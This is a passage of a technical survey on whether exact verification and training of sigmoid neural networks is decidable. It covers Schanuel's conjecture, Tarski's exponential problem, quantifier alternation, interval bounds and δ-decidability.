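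Schanuel's conjecture rules out accidental relations, while the weak form allows them as long as a program can tell them from near misses. Karimov and colleagues illustrate the difference with the number p(ln 2, ln 3, ln 5), where p is a nonzero polynomial. This number is never zero under Schanuel's conjecture, but under the weak form it might be, and one can compute how many digits are enough to find out. A verifier that relied on η would need a proof that its values of η are correct, since too small a value would make it accept a near miss as an exact solution.

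### A shorter list of axioms

In March 2026 Berarducci and Gallinaro gave axioms that are much simpler than Macintyre and Wilkie's. They describe an ordered field with a function exp, and besides the usual rules for an ordered field they require that

- exp is its own derivative,
- exp(0) = 1, and
- every nonempty set that a formula can define has a least upper bound if it has any upper bound.

Other familiar rules, such as exp(x + y) = exp(x)·exp(y), follow from these axioms. If Schanuel's conjecture holds for real numbers, the axioms are complete, as several logicians had conjectured. A decision procedure can then list all proofs from the axioms until one proves or refutes the sentence, without using Newton's method or a separate zero test. In principle, a safety proof for a sigmoid network could use only these axioms and the rules of logic.

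Without the conjecture, the axioms might be incomplete because number systems other than the real numbers also satisfy them. Some of these systems contain infinitesimals, positive numbers smaller than 1/n for every whole number n. An expression that is zero in the real numbers might be a nonzero infinitesimal in such a system. The axioms could then neither prove nor refute that it is zero. Berarducci and Gallinaro use Schanuel's conjecture to rule this out. They also note that the weak conjecture is enough if one adds its gaps, the values 1/η, to the axioms.

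Here too, every sentence the procedure proves is true of the real numbers, whether or not the conjecture holds. If the axioms are incomplete, the search for a proof will run forever on some sentences.

### From the exponential theory back to networks

Verifying sigmoid networks could still be easier than deciding T_exp, because the sentences that come from networks are of a special kind. Isac and colleagues addressed this in their Theorem 1. They consider networks that may use ReLU, sigmoid, tanh and a less common function called NLReLU, defined as

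NLReLU(x) = ln(ReLU(x) + 1).

Isac and colleagues prove that verifying these networks is decidable if and only if T_exp is. One direction uses the same kind of translation as before, rewriting y = NLReLU(x) as exp(y) = ReLU(x) + 1. The other direction is harder because linear conditions in a verification query allow adding variables and multiplying them by fixed rational numbers, but not multiplying two variables together. The proof therefore builds multiplication and the exponential out of the activation functions.

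They begin with the natural logarithm. A query can use a neuron backwards, because "there exists a with σ(a) = x" makes a the inverse sigmoid of x. For x between 0 and 1, the three functions give:

- σ⁻¹(x) = ln(x) − ln(1 − x)
- 2·tanh⁻¹(x) = ln(1 + x) − ln(1 − x)
- NLReLU(x) = ln(1 + x)

The unwanted terms cancel, so that

σ⁻¹(x) − 2·tanh⁻¹(x) + NLReLU(x) = ln(x).

At x = 0.5 the left side is 0 − 1.0986 + 0.4055 = −0.6931, which is ln 0.5. For x above 1, the definition is simpler, because NLReLU(x − 1) = ln(x).

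Multiplication can be expressed using logarithms and addition, since for positive a, b and c, the equation c = a·b is equivalent to ln(c) = ln(a) + ln(b). A case distinction handles zero and negative numbers. The exponential is the inverse of the logarithm, so y = exp(x) means ln(y) = x.

This is enough to express every existential sentence of T_exp as a query. To also cover sentences with alternating quantifiers, Isac and colleagues use the function exp(1/(1 + x²)) instead of exp. They chose it because Macintyre and Wilkie had shown how to remove the alternation for that function and had proved that deciding its theory would decide T_exp.

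### How much depends on NLReLU

The theorem names four activation functions, but they don't contribute equally. Tanh is redundant, because a rescaled sigmoid can replace it. NLReLU is the essential addition. In fact it can define multiplication without any help from the sigmoid. Because (1 + a)(1 + b) = 1 + a + b + a·b, nonnegative numbers a, b and c satisfy c = a·b exactly when

NLReLU(a) + NLReLU(b) = NLReLU(a + b + c).

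For example, with a = 2 and b = 3, ln 3 + ln 4 = ln 12, and 12 = 1 + 2 + 3 + 6, where 6 is ab. Reciprocals can be defined from products, and ln(x) for x below 1 is −ln(1/x). The hard half of the theorem therefore holds even for networks that contain no sigmoid, so it does not show that verifying an ordinary sigmoid network is as hard as deciding T_exp.

Isac and colleagues write that their second reduction requires NLReLU, which is less mainstream than the other functions, and that they aim to remove this requirement. They suggest combining a decision procedure for sigmoid and tanh with one for ordinary real arithmetic. The standard way to do this, the Nelson–Oppen method, does not apply directly because the two theories share symbols such as addition. In April 2026, Bollig's *Verification of Neural Networks* still stated the equivalence with NLReLU included. A November 2026 overview of hardness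 results for exact verification, by Bournez and colleagues, names the exponential, the Gaussian and arctan among the activations that such results cover, but not sigmoid or tanh.

The gap disappears if the conditions on inputs and outputs may contain products. For a neuron y = σ(x), the condition u·(1 − y) = y forces u = exp(x). A single layer of sigmoids with polynomial conditions can therefore express every existential sentence of T_exp. *Complexity of Neural Network Training and ETR* points out that an algorithm that decides the existential sentences would make all of T_exp decidable.

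With linear conditions, NLReLU also seems unnecessary. Isac and colleagues' method of defining the logarithm everywhere no longer works under these conditions, but we can instead represent each positive number by its logarithm. Let A, B and C be the logarithms of positive numbers a, b and c, and let k = ln 2, so that σ(k) = 2/3.

1. The equation c = a·b becomes C = A + B.
2. The equation c = a + b becomes 2·σ(A − C) = σ(A − B + k). The left side equals 2a/(a + c) and the right side equals 2a/(2a + b), so they agree exactly when c = a + b. For 1 + 2 = 3, both sides are 0.5.
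3. A number t between 0 and 1 has the logarithm T exactly when 2·σ(T) = σ(s + k), where s is the number with σ(s) = t. Both sides then equal 2t/(1 + t).
4. The logarithm of exp(t) is t itself. The condition in step 3 therefore links a number t, represented by its logarithm T, to exp(t), which t represents. Since 1/(1 + x²) lies between 0 and 1 for every nonzero x, this expresses the function exp(1/(1 + x²)), and x = 0 is a separate case.

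Once zero and negative numbers are treated as separate cases, every existential sentence that Isac and colleagues need becomes a query about sigmoid neurons with linear conditions. A sound and complete verifier for plain sigmoid networks would then decide T_exp. The steps are elementary enough to check by hand, but neither Isac and colleagues nor Bollig gives this argument, so a paper that cites Theorem 1 for networks with only sigmoid and tanh still claims more than the theorem states.

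These queries let the inputs range over all real numbers, whereas engineers usually verify a network on a closed box. Restricting the inputs to a box would probably not make an exact verifier easier to find. The only part of Macintyre and Wilkie's procedure that can fail to halt is the zero test, which concerns a root that Newton's method has already confined to a small box. An exact verifier that worked only on boxes could therefore carry out that test.

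### Training a sigmoid network

*Complexity of Neural Network Training and ETR*, by Hankala, Hannula, Kontinen and Virtema, establishes a similar equivalence for training sigmoid networks, without requiring NLReLU. An instance consists of an architecture, finitely many rational data points, a cost function and a rational threshold. The question is whether some real weights and biases make the total error meet the threshold. NLReLU is unnecessary because the weights are unknowns, so the network itself can compute the products.

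The proof begins with constraints of four forms,

x = 1, x + y + z = 0, x·y + 1 = 0 and x + f(y) = 0,

where f is the activation function. Together these can express any existential sentence about the real numbers with addition, multiplication, order and f. The construction represents each variable by the weight of a trainable connection. When a signal passes through two trainable connections in a row, the network multiplies it by both weights, which gives the constraint on x·y. A neuron with activation f gives the last constraint, and all other neurons simply pass on the sum of their inputs. The data points are chosen so that some weights fit all of them with zero error exactly when the constraints have a solution.

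It follows that training networks with sigmoid activations is decidable if and only if T_exp is. Training is therefore conditionally decidable for the same reason as verification, but it is undecidable with sine activations.

Hankala and colleagues also show that training is semi-decidable for both sigmoid and sine networks if the total error must be strictly below the threshold. A search through all rational weights finds a solution whenever one exists, just as a search through rational inputs finds an output strictly above a threshold.

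If the error may equal the threshold, the only successful weights might be irrational, and this search can miss them. The paper therefore uses the fact that a solution exists exactly when there is a distance d such that, for every margin ε > 0, some weights within distance d of zero satisfy the constraints with an error below ε. This places the problem on the third level of the *arithmetical hierarchy*, which classifies problems by how many alternating unbounded searches they involve. Semi-decidable problems are on the first level.

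It is not known whether sigmoid training with equality is harder than semi-decidable, and this question is Tarski's problem again. If the true existential sentences with exponentials were semi-decidable, a program could list them all. Adding them to Macintyre and Wilkie's general axioms would give a complete list of axioms, so T_exp would be decidable.

### Prospects for an unconditional answer

According to Karimov and colleagues, leading number theorists of the 1970s thought Schanuel's conjecture was very likely true but extremely hard to prove, and little has changed since. Jones and Servi likewise describe it as "thought to be out of reach". They looked instead for another function that could be added to real arithmetic while provably keeping it decidable. Their example is a power function x^α whose exponent α cannot be defined by any formula with the exponential. Choosing such an exponent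 avoids the coincidences that Schanuel's conjecture would exclude. Sigmoid networks don't allow a similar choice, because their definition fixes the exponential function and training fixes the weights.

Tarski's problem also remained open in 2026. Bollig lists the decidability of T_exp as unknown, and Berarducci and Gallinaro, in their June 2026 version, prove it only under the conjecture.

The proved cases of Schanuel's conjecture help with very shallow networks. By the Lindemann–Weierstrass theorem of 1885, neither e nor any root of e satisfies a polynomial equation with rational coefficients. At a rational input, a network with one layer of sigmoids computes a rational expression in a single root of e, exp(1/d). A program can therefore decide by algebra whether the output equals a given rational threshold.

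This argument fails with a second layer. A sigmoid neuron with input 1 outputs e/(e + 1). If a second sigmoid neuron with rational weight w and bias b receives that value, it outputs 2/3 exactly when w·e/(e + 1) + b = ln 2. Schanuel's conjecture implies that this never happens, because it rules out any polynomial relation between e and ln 2. Nobody has proved that no such relation exists.

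## Existential queries and queries with alternating quantifiers

A verification query contains only "there exists" quantifiers, whereas sentences of T_exp may mix "for all" and "there exists" in any order. Most specifications that engineers write become existential when negated, but a few do not. For networks built from the exponential function, mixing the quantifiers doesn't change whether a decision algorithm exists. In some other theories it does, and mixing them usually increases the computation required.

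### Specifications that a single search can refute

Bollig defines a specification language called neural network logic. Its formulas are built from comparisons between linear expressions with rational coefficients, using "not", "or" and quantifiers over real numbers. The only addition to linear arithmetic is the formula N(x) = y, which holds when the network N maps the vector x to the vector y. A formula can contain several networks, or the same network several times.

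In the formulas below, R is a region defined by linear conditions, and argmax(y) is the set of positions where y is largest. For a classifier, these positions correspond to the predicted class or classes.

- **Robustness.** For all x, x′, y, y′: if x is in R, x′ is within distance ε of x, N(x) = y and N(x′) = y′, then argmax(y) = argmax(y′). If R contains a single photograph, this is local robustness.
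- **Fairness.** For all x, x′, y, y′: if x and x′ are in R and agree on every feature that is not sensitive, N(x) = y and N(x′) = y′, then argmax(y) = argmax(y′).
- **Injectivity.** For all x, x′, y: if N(x) = y and N(x′) = y, then x = x′.
- **Equivalence of two networks.** For all x, y, y′: if x is in R, N₁(x) = y and N₂(x) = y′, then argmax(y) = argmax(y′).

These specifications use only "for all" quantifiers, so the negation of each is an existential query. A counterexample to fairness might be two loan applicants who differ only in gender and get different decisions. A counterexample to equivalence is an input that the two networks classify differently. If there is none, an engineer can replace a large network with a smaller one. Isac and colleagues point out that a verifier for single networks can also check equivalence if one joins the two networks and adds a few neurons that compare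 their outputs.

Some formulas that use both quantifiers can be rewritten with only universal ones. Bollig writes the Manhattan distance between x and x′ with auxiliary variables z for the absolute differences, and puts "there exists z" inside the "if" part of the robustness formula. Since "if there exists z with A, then B" means the same as "for all z, if A then B", this quantifier can be made universal. Bollig also expresses the property that reordering the inputs never changes the output as "for all x there exists y such that N maps every reordering of x to y". A network has exactly one output for each input, so this is equivalent to "for all x and y, if N(x) = y, then N maps every reordering of x to y".

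A quantifier over a finite list also causes no difficulty. Wurm (2024), in *Robustness Verification in Neural Networks*, considers the property that there exists a class j such that every input near a given point belongs to j. A verifier can check the classes one at a time, and each check is the negation of an existential query.

### Specifications that alternate

A network is surjective if it can produce every output:

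for all y there exists x such that N(x) = y.

A counterexample to surjectivity is an output y that no input produces. Confirming a candidate y requires proving that N(x) ≠ y for every x. A single existential search therefore can't refute surjectivity directly, as it can robustness.

If the last hidden layer of a network consists of sigmoids, its outputs are bounded, so it can never reach every real number. A more useful specification asks whether a controller can issue every command in some range S:

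for all y in S there exists x in R such that N(x) = y.

The opposite order, "there exists, for all", arises in the search for a certificate. Suppose a controller N reads a state x, a single number, and the next state is x + N(x). The system starts between −1 and 1 and must stay between −2 and 2. An interval from −p to p is an invariant that proves this if

there exists p with 1 ≤ p ≤ 2 such that for all x and u, if −p ≤ x ≤ p and N(x) = u, then −p ≤ x + u ≤ p.

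For N(x) = −tanh(x), the value p = 1 works, because x − tanh(x) stays between −0.24 and 0.24 on that interval. Checking a particular p takes only universal quantifiers, but asking whether a suitable p exists adds an existential quantifier, so the quantifiers alternate.

Karimov and colleagues describe a result of the same form for linear systems, in which a matrix A repeatedly updates a starting point s to As, A²s and so on. The task is to find an invariant, definable by a formula with the exponential, that keeps these points out of a forbidden set. If such an invariant exists, then one exists in a family that depends on a single number t₀, so the task reduces to deciding a sentence of T_exp: there exists t₀ such that, for all points x, the conditions for an invariant hold. An algorithm can decide this sentence if Schanuel's conjecture is true, or unconditionally if the forbidden set is defined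 without the exponential.

Designing a controller also has this pattern, because one wants weights that work for all states. The weights in Bollig's formula N(x) = y are fixed rational numbers, so one can't quantify over them. In T_exp, one can do so by writing out each neuron's equation with its weights as variables. One can also express in T_exp whether a smaller network could replace a given one on all inputs, provided that the smaller network may have arbitrary real weights. No formula with the exponential can require the weights to be rational, because the rational numbers are not a finite union of points and intervals.

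### Quantifiers that do not involve the network

Papers differ on which formulas count as verification problems. Isac and colleagues define a query as an existential formula. Ivanov and colleagues consider statements of the form "if the input satisfies ξ, then the output satisfies ψ", where ξ and ψ may contain alternating quantifiers.

This second definition looks much broader, but the additional quantifiers can be removed. They occur only inside ξ and ψ, which contain no exponentials, and Tarski's method turns any such formula into an equivalent one without quantifiers. One of the example formulas that Ivanov and colleagues give is

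there exists w such that x·w² + y·w + z = 0.

We can use school algebra to replace "there is a real t with xt² + yt + z = 0" with "x ≠ 0 and y² ≥ 4xz, or x = 0 and y ≠ 0, or x = y = z = 0". After such replacements, the negation of every property of this form is an existential sentence. The main gain over a definition that allows only linear conditions is that regions may have curved boundaries.

Surjectivity does not fit this form because it quantifies over the network's input after fixing the output. Bollig's logic can express it, since quantifiers may appear in any order around N(x) = y.

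### From existential sentences to all of T_exp

An algorithm that decides the existential sentences of T_exp could be used to decide all its sentences. A program could use it to add the true existential sentences to Macintyre and Wilkie's general axioms. The resulting axioms are complete, so the program could then decide any sentence by searching for a proof of it or of its negation. T_exp is therefore decidable if and only if its existential part is, and this equivalence doesn't depend on Schanuel's conjecture.

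Theorem 1 of Isac and colleagues covers networks that may use ReLU, sigmoid, tanh and NLReLU. For these networks, a sound and complete verifier for existential queries could be turned into one for every formula in Bollig's logic, including those for surjectivity and the search for invariants. A proof that the alternating specifications are undecidable would therefore show that the existential queries are undecidable too.

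Bollig's version of the theorem translates between formulas of the logic with these four activation functions and formulas with the exponential, without restricting the quantifiers. It therefore compares all specifications with all of T_exp. Isac and colleagues prove the stronger statement that a verifier for existential queries alone would suffice to decide T_exp. A paper that cites only Bollig's translation for this stronger statement still needs the argument above or the different proof by Isac and colleagues.

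### Finding the existential equivalent of a formula

Another way to extend an algorithm for existential sentences to all sentences would be to translate each sentence into an equivalent existential one and run the algorithm on that. Wilkie proved in 1996 that every formula with the exponential has an existential equivalent. For example, the formula "for all y, exp(y) ≠ x" holds exactly when x is zero or negative, so it is equivalent to "there exists z such that x = −z²". The method would also need a program that computes such an equivalent for any sentence.

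Wilkie's theorem guarantees that an equivalent existential formula exists but doesn't provide a way to compute it. A program can list all existential formulas, but it also has to recognise the right one. Isac and colleagues write that they know of no general method for this, so their proof instead uses exp(1/(1 + x²)), for which Macintyre and Wilkie had shown how to compute existential equivalents. Since 1/(1 + x²) is always positive and at most 1, this function uses the exponential only on a bounded interval.

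The detour is valid but avoidable. The constructions in their proof also express exp, so a verifier for their networks would decide the existential sentences of T_exp directly. The search through proofs then decides all other sentences, and no step has to compute an existential equivalent.

If T_exp is decidable, existential equivalents are computable. Given a formula φ(x), a program can go through the existential formulas ψ(x) and use the decision algorithm to check whether φ(x) and ψ(x) agree for all x. The search ends because, by Wilkie's theorem, every formula has an existential equivalent. Schanuel's conjecture therefore implies that there is a general method for computing these equivalents.

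For many practical specifications, a program can compute an existential equivalent without relying on any conjecture. Berarducci and Gallinaro prove unconditionally that a list of axioms for the exponential restricted to the interval from −1 to 1 is *model complete*. This means that every formula has an existential equivalent and the equivalence is provable from the axioms, so a program can find the existential formula by searching through proofs. If a specification applies a sigmoid network only to inputs from a fixed box, one can compute a bound B on the absolute value of any neuron's input z. For a whole number k larger than B, exp(z) = exp(z/k)^k, and z/k lies between −1 and 1. One can therefore write the whole specification, whatever its quantifiers, using the restricted exponential, and a program can make it existential. Deciding whether the resulting sentence is true still requires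 a zero test.

### Theories in which alternation matters

The theory of the rational numbers with addition and multiplication was for a long time the standard example of an undecidable theory whose existential part might still be decidable. Julia Robinson showed in 1949 that a first-order formula can single out the integers among the rational numbers. Any question about integer equations can therefore be written as a sentence about rational numbers, so the full theory is undecidable. Her formula is not existential, however, so the result did not settle whether an algorithm can decide which polynomial equations have rational solutions.

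Later work reduced the amount of alternation needed. In 2016 Jochen Koenigsmann found an existential formula for the rational numbers that are not integers. With it, one can express the statement that an equation p(x₁, …, xₙ) = 0 has no integer solution:

for all rational x₁, …, xₙ, either some xᵢ is not an integer or p(x₁, …, xₙ) ≠ 0.

This sentence has the form "for all, there exists", so even sentences with a single quantifier alternation are undecidable over the rational numbers. In July 2026, *ℚ∖ℤ is diophantine over ℚ with 7 unknowns* showed that nine universal quantifiers followed by seven existential ones are enough for undecidability. Whether purely existential sentences are decidable was still an open problem at that time.

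OpenAI proved later in 2026 that no algorithm can decide which polynomial equations have rational solutions, as Sun (2026) reports in *48 unknowns for Hilbert's tenth problem over the rationals*. The existential part of the theory of the rational numbers, which older texts call open, is therefore undecidable, like the full theory. The proof did not give a single existential formula that defines the integers, but other researchers soon found one, and *ℤ is diophantine over ℚ with 26 unknowns* (2026) reduced the number of variables it needs. The undecidability proof for the existential part came 77 years after the one for the full theory. An undecidability proof for alternating sentences does not settle whether existential queries are decidable unless a separate argument connects the two, as Macintyre and Wilkie's does for the exponential.

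Existential queries and queries with alternating quantifiers still differ in decidability for the integers with addition and the sine function. In this theory the variables range over the integers, while expressions such as sin(x + y) + sin(x) take real values. Karimov and colleagues recount that Blanchard and Hieronymi proved the full theory undecidable, and that four alternating blocks of quantifiers are enough to make it so. But the existential part is decidable if Schanuel's conjecture is true.

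The expressions in this theory describe networks with sine activations, integer weights and integer inputs. For these networks, checking whether a bad input exists is conditionally decidable, but checking specifications with enough quantifier alternations is provably undecidable. Macintyre and Wilkie's axioms rule out such a difference in decidability for sigmoid networks with real inputs.

### What alternation costs

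For ReLU networks, every specification in Bollig's logic is decidable, but the complexity depends on the quantifiers. Existential queries are NP-complete, and specifications that use only "for all" are coNP-complete, where coNP is the class of problems whose no-instances have short certificates. The certificate is again the pattern of active neurons at a counterexample. Wurm proves coNP-completeness for local robustness and for the equivalence of two ReLU networks, with distance measured by the largest change in any input. The proof that such problems are in coNP also works for the Manhattan distance, but not for the Euclidean distance, which makes the conditions nonlinear.

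Wurm also studies whether a network is minimal, meaning that for every network with fewer neurons there exists an input on which the two differ. Wurm places the problem in the class Π₂ᴾ, which contains questions of the form "for every short string u there exists a short string v that passes a polynomial-time check". This class includes both NP and coNP, and most researchers believe that it is strictly larger than either. Wurm leaves open whether minimality is among the hardest problems in Π₂ᴾ. The membership proof assumes that the smaller network's weights can be written with few enough digits, which Wurm does not show.

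Bollig's algorithm for arbitrary quantifiers turns a formula without quantifiers into an automaton, a machine with finitely many states, that reads the binary digits of all the variables in parallel and accepts exactly the values that satisfy the formula. To handle "there exists x", the algorithm erases the digits of x, which can leave the automaton with several possible next states for the same input. To handle "not", it builds an automaton that accepts exactly what the old one rejected, and this can take exponentially more states if the old one had such choices. "For all" means "there does not exist a counterexample", so each alternation between quantifiers can cause another exponential increase. However, Felix Klaedtke proved that, for linear arithmetic over the real numbers, the size of the smallest automaton of a suitable kind is at most doubly exponential in the length of the formula,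 regardless of the number of alternations.

A similar gap appears when formulas may multiply variables but contain no exponentials. The existential problems form the class ∃ℝ, which lies within PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, so exponential time is enough to solve them. For arbitrary quantifiers, the general algorithm that Bollig cites takes doubly exponential time. The difference is large even for small numbers, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024 while 2 raised to the power 2¹⁰ has 309 digits.

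Macintyre and Wilkie's procedure gives no useful time bound for formulas with the exponential, with or without alternating quantifiers, even if Schanuel's conjecture is true. An algorithm for existential sentences can be turned into one for all of T_exp, but this doesn't give a time bound either, because the proof that settles a given sentence may be arbitrarily long. A fast robustness verifier would therefore show that surjectivity and the search for invariants are decidable, but it might not make either practical.

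## Queries that hold with no margin, and decisions up to a tolerance

Exact verification of a sigmoid network depends on Schanuel's conjecture only where a tool has to establish that two numbers are equal. For a network with one output and a closed box of inputs, this happens only when the threshold equals the largest output the network reaches on the box. At every other threshold, numerical bounds give the correct answer in finite time.

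### The threshold that numerical bounds cannot settle

Let N be a sigmoid network with rational weights and one output, and let B be a closed box with rational corners. N is continuous, so it has a largest value M on B. To find out whether the output exceeds a rational threshold c anywhere on B, a tool can run two searches in parallel:

- Sampling: run the search through rational inputs described earlier, and stop when some output is certainly above c.
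- Bounding: cut B into smaller and smaller boxes, compute an upper bound on the output over each one, and stop when every bound is below c.

The bounds can come from interval arithmetic, which replaces each number with an interval that contains it. If x₁ and x₂ lie between 0 and 1, then x₁ − x₂ lies between −1 and 1, and σ(x₁ − x₂) lies between σ(−1) and σ(1). Continuing layer by layer gives an interval that contains every output on the box. The interval may also contain values that N never takes, because the calculation treats neurons in the same layer as if they could vary independently.

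This excess shrinks with the box. The slope of the sigmoid is at most 1/4, so a neuron's output interval is at most a quarter as wide as its input interval. If the absolute values of the weights into each neuron sum to at most W, a box of width w gives an output interval no wider than W·(W/4)ᴸ·w after L hidden layers, apart from rounding errors that the tool can make arbitrarily small. *Quasi-decidability of a Fragment of the First-order Theory of Real Numbers* (Franek, Ratschan and Zgliczynski, 2013) requires the same two properties of every function it allows: the interval must contain all values on the box, and its width must go to zero as the box shrinks.

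There are three cases.

1. If c < M, the output exceeds c at a point where N is largest and, by continuity, at all nearby points of B. Sampling eventually tries a rational point among them and stops.
2. If c > M, bounding eventually produces output intervals narrower than c − M. Each interval contains a true output, which is at most M, so every upper bound is below c and bounding stops.
3. If c = M, no output exceeds c, so sampling never stops. The small box that contains a maximum point always has an upper bound of at least M, so bounding never stops either.

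When c = M, the answer also depends on the wording, because "the output never exceeds c" is true but "the output always stays below c" is false. For any other c, the statements are both true or both false.

A tool cannot determine in advance whether c = M. After a long run, it may have shown that M lies within 10⁻⁹ of c, but M could still equal c or differ from it in the tenth decimal place. Recognising the boundary case is as hard as exact verification. If a program could determine whether c = M for every network, box and threshold, we could settle every query of this kind by running that program first and then, if c ≠ M, running the two searches.

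Gao and colleagues prove a more general result about sentences with bounded variables. If no algorithm can decide which sentences in some class are true, then no algorithm can decide which sentences keep their truth value when one relaxes their constraints slightly. If the whole theory is decidable, an algorithm can also decide which sentences keep their truth value, because the claim that a sentence does so is itself a sentence of the theory.

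### A network whose output is always 1

The network f(x) = σ(x) + σ(−x) has one input and two sigmoid neurons, and its output is 1 for every x. Suppose that x lies between −1 and 1. On a smaller interval from a to b, σ(x) is at most σ(b), and σ(−x) is at most σ(−a), which equals 1 − σ(a). Interval arithmetic adds the two bounds, although no single x attains both, and gets

1 + σ(b) − σ(a).

The excess over 1 is at most (b − a)/4, so a tool can prove that f stays below 1.001 by using intervals of width 0.004. It needs 500 of them to cover the range from −1 to 1, or 463 if it uses wider intervals where the sigmoid is flatter.

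No number of intervals is enough to prove that f never exceeds 1. If the range is cut into k intervals, the excesses σ(b) − σ(a) always add up to σ(1) − σ(−1), which is about 0.462, so at least one excess is 0.462/k or more. Proving that f stays below 1.000001 therefore takes at least 462,118 intervals, and the number keeps growing as the threshold approaches 1.

Sharper numerical methods need fewer intervals but also fail at the threshold 1. For example, a tool can compute f at the midpoint of each interval and use interval arithmetic to bound how fast f changes from there. This proves the threshold 1.001 with 14 intervals. The slope of f is always zero, but the computed bound on the slope is positive on every interval, so the resulting bound on f stays slightly above 1.

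The claim follows from algebra. With z = exp(−x), we have σ(x) = 1/(1 + z) and σ(−x) = z/(1 + z), so f(x) = (1 + z)/(1 + z) = 1. The proof uses only arithmetic and the rule exp(x)·exp(−x) = 1. A search through all proofs from general facts about the exponential, as in Macintyre and Wilkie's procedure, would eventually find this proof.

### Properties that never have a margin

An engineer who picks a threshold such as 3 has no reason to expect it to equal M exactly. Boundary cases arise more often when a specification compares a network with itself or with another network.

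Suppose someone rewrites a network N as N′, for instance by replacing tanh neurons with rescaled sigmoids, and wants to prove that the function has not changed. The query is whether |N(x) − N′(x)| > 0 for some x in the box. If the networks differ anywhere in the box, sampling finds a point where they do. If they are equal, their largest difference is 0, which is also the threshold, so proving a correct rewrite with zero tolerance is always a boundary case. The example above is such a query, with N′ constantly equal to 1.

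Monotonicity has the same problem. A lender might require that an applicant's score never falls when income rises and everything else stays the same. A violation is a pair of inputs x and x′ that differ only in income, with x′ having the larger income, such that N(x) − N(x′) > 0. This difference is 0 when the incomes are equal, so its largest value for a monotone network is exactly 0. A tool can restore the margin by checking instead whether the derivative of N with respect to income is positive everywhere on the box. If so, the derivative has a positive minimum there, and interval bounds will eventually prove that it is positive.

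For piecewise-linear networks, zero tolerance does not affect decidability, because solvers can do linear arithmetic exactly. In *On Neural Network Equivalence Checking using SMT Solvers*, Eleftheriadis, Kekatos and colleagues (2022) used the general-purpose solver Z3 to prove that two identical copies of an image classifier with 5.6 million parameters agree on every input. The proof took about 24 minutes, and it probably helped that both halves of the formula were the same. When they compared a classifier with 7,960 parameters to a copy with two parameters changed, Z3 exceeded its ten-minute limit even with generous tolerances. They did not attempt sigmoid or tanh networks, because most solvers like Z3 cannot handle exponentials, and used a piecewise-linear substitute for tanh.

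A query with a small margin can take a long time to solve even when exact arithmetic is available. *Geometric Path Enumeration for Equivalence Verification of Neural Networks* (2021) compares networks for aircraft collision avoidance with modified versions of them, using tolerances from 500 down to 0.005. Solving times rose as the tolerance shrank, and a method based on integer programming timed out on three of four networks at tolerances of 0.05 and below.

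A tool can sometimes prove that two smooth networks have equal outputs without computing any bounds, because if a = b, then σ(a) = σ(b) for any function σ. The tool can match the networks' inputs and then their intermediate values, using algebraic rules where their calculations differ. *Verifying Computational Graphs in Production-Grade Distributed Machine Learning Frameworks* (2025) proposes this method for checking that a model split across several devices still computes the same function as the original.

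*Verify Implementation Equivalence of Large Models* (Zhan, Xia and Hu, 2026) applies the idea to models implemented in two software libraries, HuggingFace Transformers and vLLM. Its tool, Emerge, detected 10 of 13 known bugs and 8 new issues that developers later confirmed. Emerge finds candidate rules by running both versions of a model and looking for intermediate values that agree to within 0.01. It then checks each rule with a logical solver if it can, and otherwise with random tests. Its verdict of "equivalent" is therefore a proof only if the solver proved every rule Emerge used. If Emerge reaches its iteration limit without matching the outputs, the two versions may still be equivalent.

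A tool can also bound the difference between two networks directly, instead of bounding each network and subtracting. If the inputs to two sigmoid neurons differ by at most d, their outputs differ by at most d/4. For identical copies the bound is zero in every layer, so this method handles that boundary case, but it can fail when a rewrite changes the layout of the neurons. *Encrypted Neural Networks without Overflows* (2026) uses such bounds to compare a network with a copy whose activation functions are polynomials. The polynomials only approximate the original functions, so the useful question is how large the difference can get.

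### Decisions up to a tolerance

Gao and colleagues introduced *δ-decidability*, which changes the problem so that an algorithm never has to recognise an exact equality. Gao, Avigad and Clarke (2012), in *δ-Complete Decision Procedures for Satisfiability over the Reals*, state the version that solvers use for existential queries. All variables must have bounded ranges, and the user chooses a rational tolerance δ > 0. The *δ-weakening* of a query replaces a condition N(x) ≥ c by N(x) ≥ c − δ and an equation g(x) = 0 by |g(x)| ≤ δ. The algorithm always stops with one of two answers:

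- "unsat", which guarantees that the original query is false;
- "δ-sat", which guarantees that the δ-weakening is true.

If both guarantees hold, the algorithm may give either answer.

When the query asks for an unsafe input, "unsat" proves that the network is safe, with no error. "δ-sat" shows only that some output comes within δ of the threshold or passes it, so the network might be unsafe, or safe with a margin of at most δ.

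A user who would rather be certain about violations can ask about the threshold c + δ. "Unsat" then proves that the output stays below c + δ, and "δ-sat" proves that it reaches c somewhere. This matches the original theorem by Gao and colleagues, in which the algorithm reports either that a sentence is true or that a slightly stronger sentence is false.

For the query N(x) ≥ c, the algorithm can work as follows:

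1. Use sampling and bounding to find a number m within δ/4 of the maximum M. This always succeeds, because the best sampled output and the highest upper bound both approach M.
2. If m ≥ c − δ/2, answer "δ-sat". This is correct because M is then at least c − 3δ/4.
3. If m < c − δ/2, answer "unsat". This is correct because M is then below c − δ/4.

An error in m can change the answer only when both answers are allowed. For the network f and the query f(x) > 1, this algorithm returns "δ-sat" for every δ, so it never proves that f does not exceed 1. For the query f(x) ≥ 1.001 with δ = 0.0005, it must return "unsat", which proves the slightly weaker specification that f stays below 1.001.

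Gao and colleagues extend the method to sentences with alternating quantifiers by turning each sentence into one number. They use a maximum for "there exists" and "or", and a minimum for "for all" and "and". If the specification is that a controller can issue every command in some range, the algorithm proves either that the controller cannot issue some command in that range or that it can come within δ of every one.

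The meaning of "δ-sat" depends on how one writes the query. The algorithm above treats the network as a single function and relaxes only the final threshold. If a query instead has a separate equation h = σ(z) for each neuron, "unsat" remains exact, but the δ-weakening allows an error of δ at every neuron, and later layers can amplify these errors. In a network with three hidden layers, where the absolute values of the weights into each neuron add up to 40, each hidden layer after the first can multiply the earlier error by 10 and add another δ. The error can therefore reach 111δ after the third hidden layer and 4,440δ at the output. With δ = 0.001, "δ-sat" could come from an output that is 4.44 away from anything the real network produces.

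Ivanov and colleagues' result for exact verification is conditional, but they also note that sigmoid verification is δ-decidable without assuming any conjecture. The results are compatible because exact verification and δ-decision are different problems.

One can also keep the exact question and give up the guarantee that the algorithm stops. Franek and colleagues call a class of sentences *quasi-decidable* if some algorithm never gives a wrong answer and always stops on *robust* sentences. A sentence is robust if its truth value does not change under any sufficiently small change to the functions in it. Combining sampling and bounding gives such an algorithm for threshold queries, since a query is robust exactly when c ≠ M.

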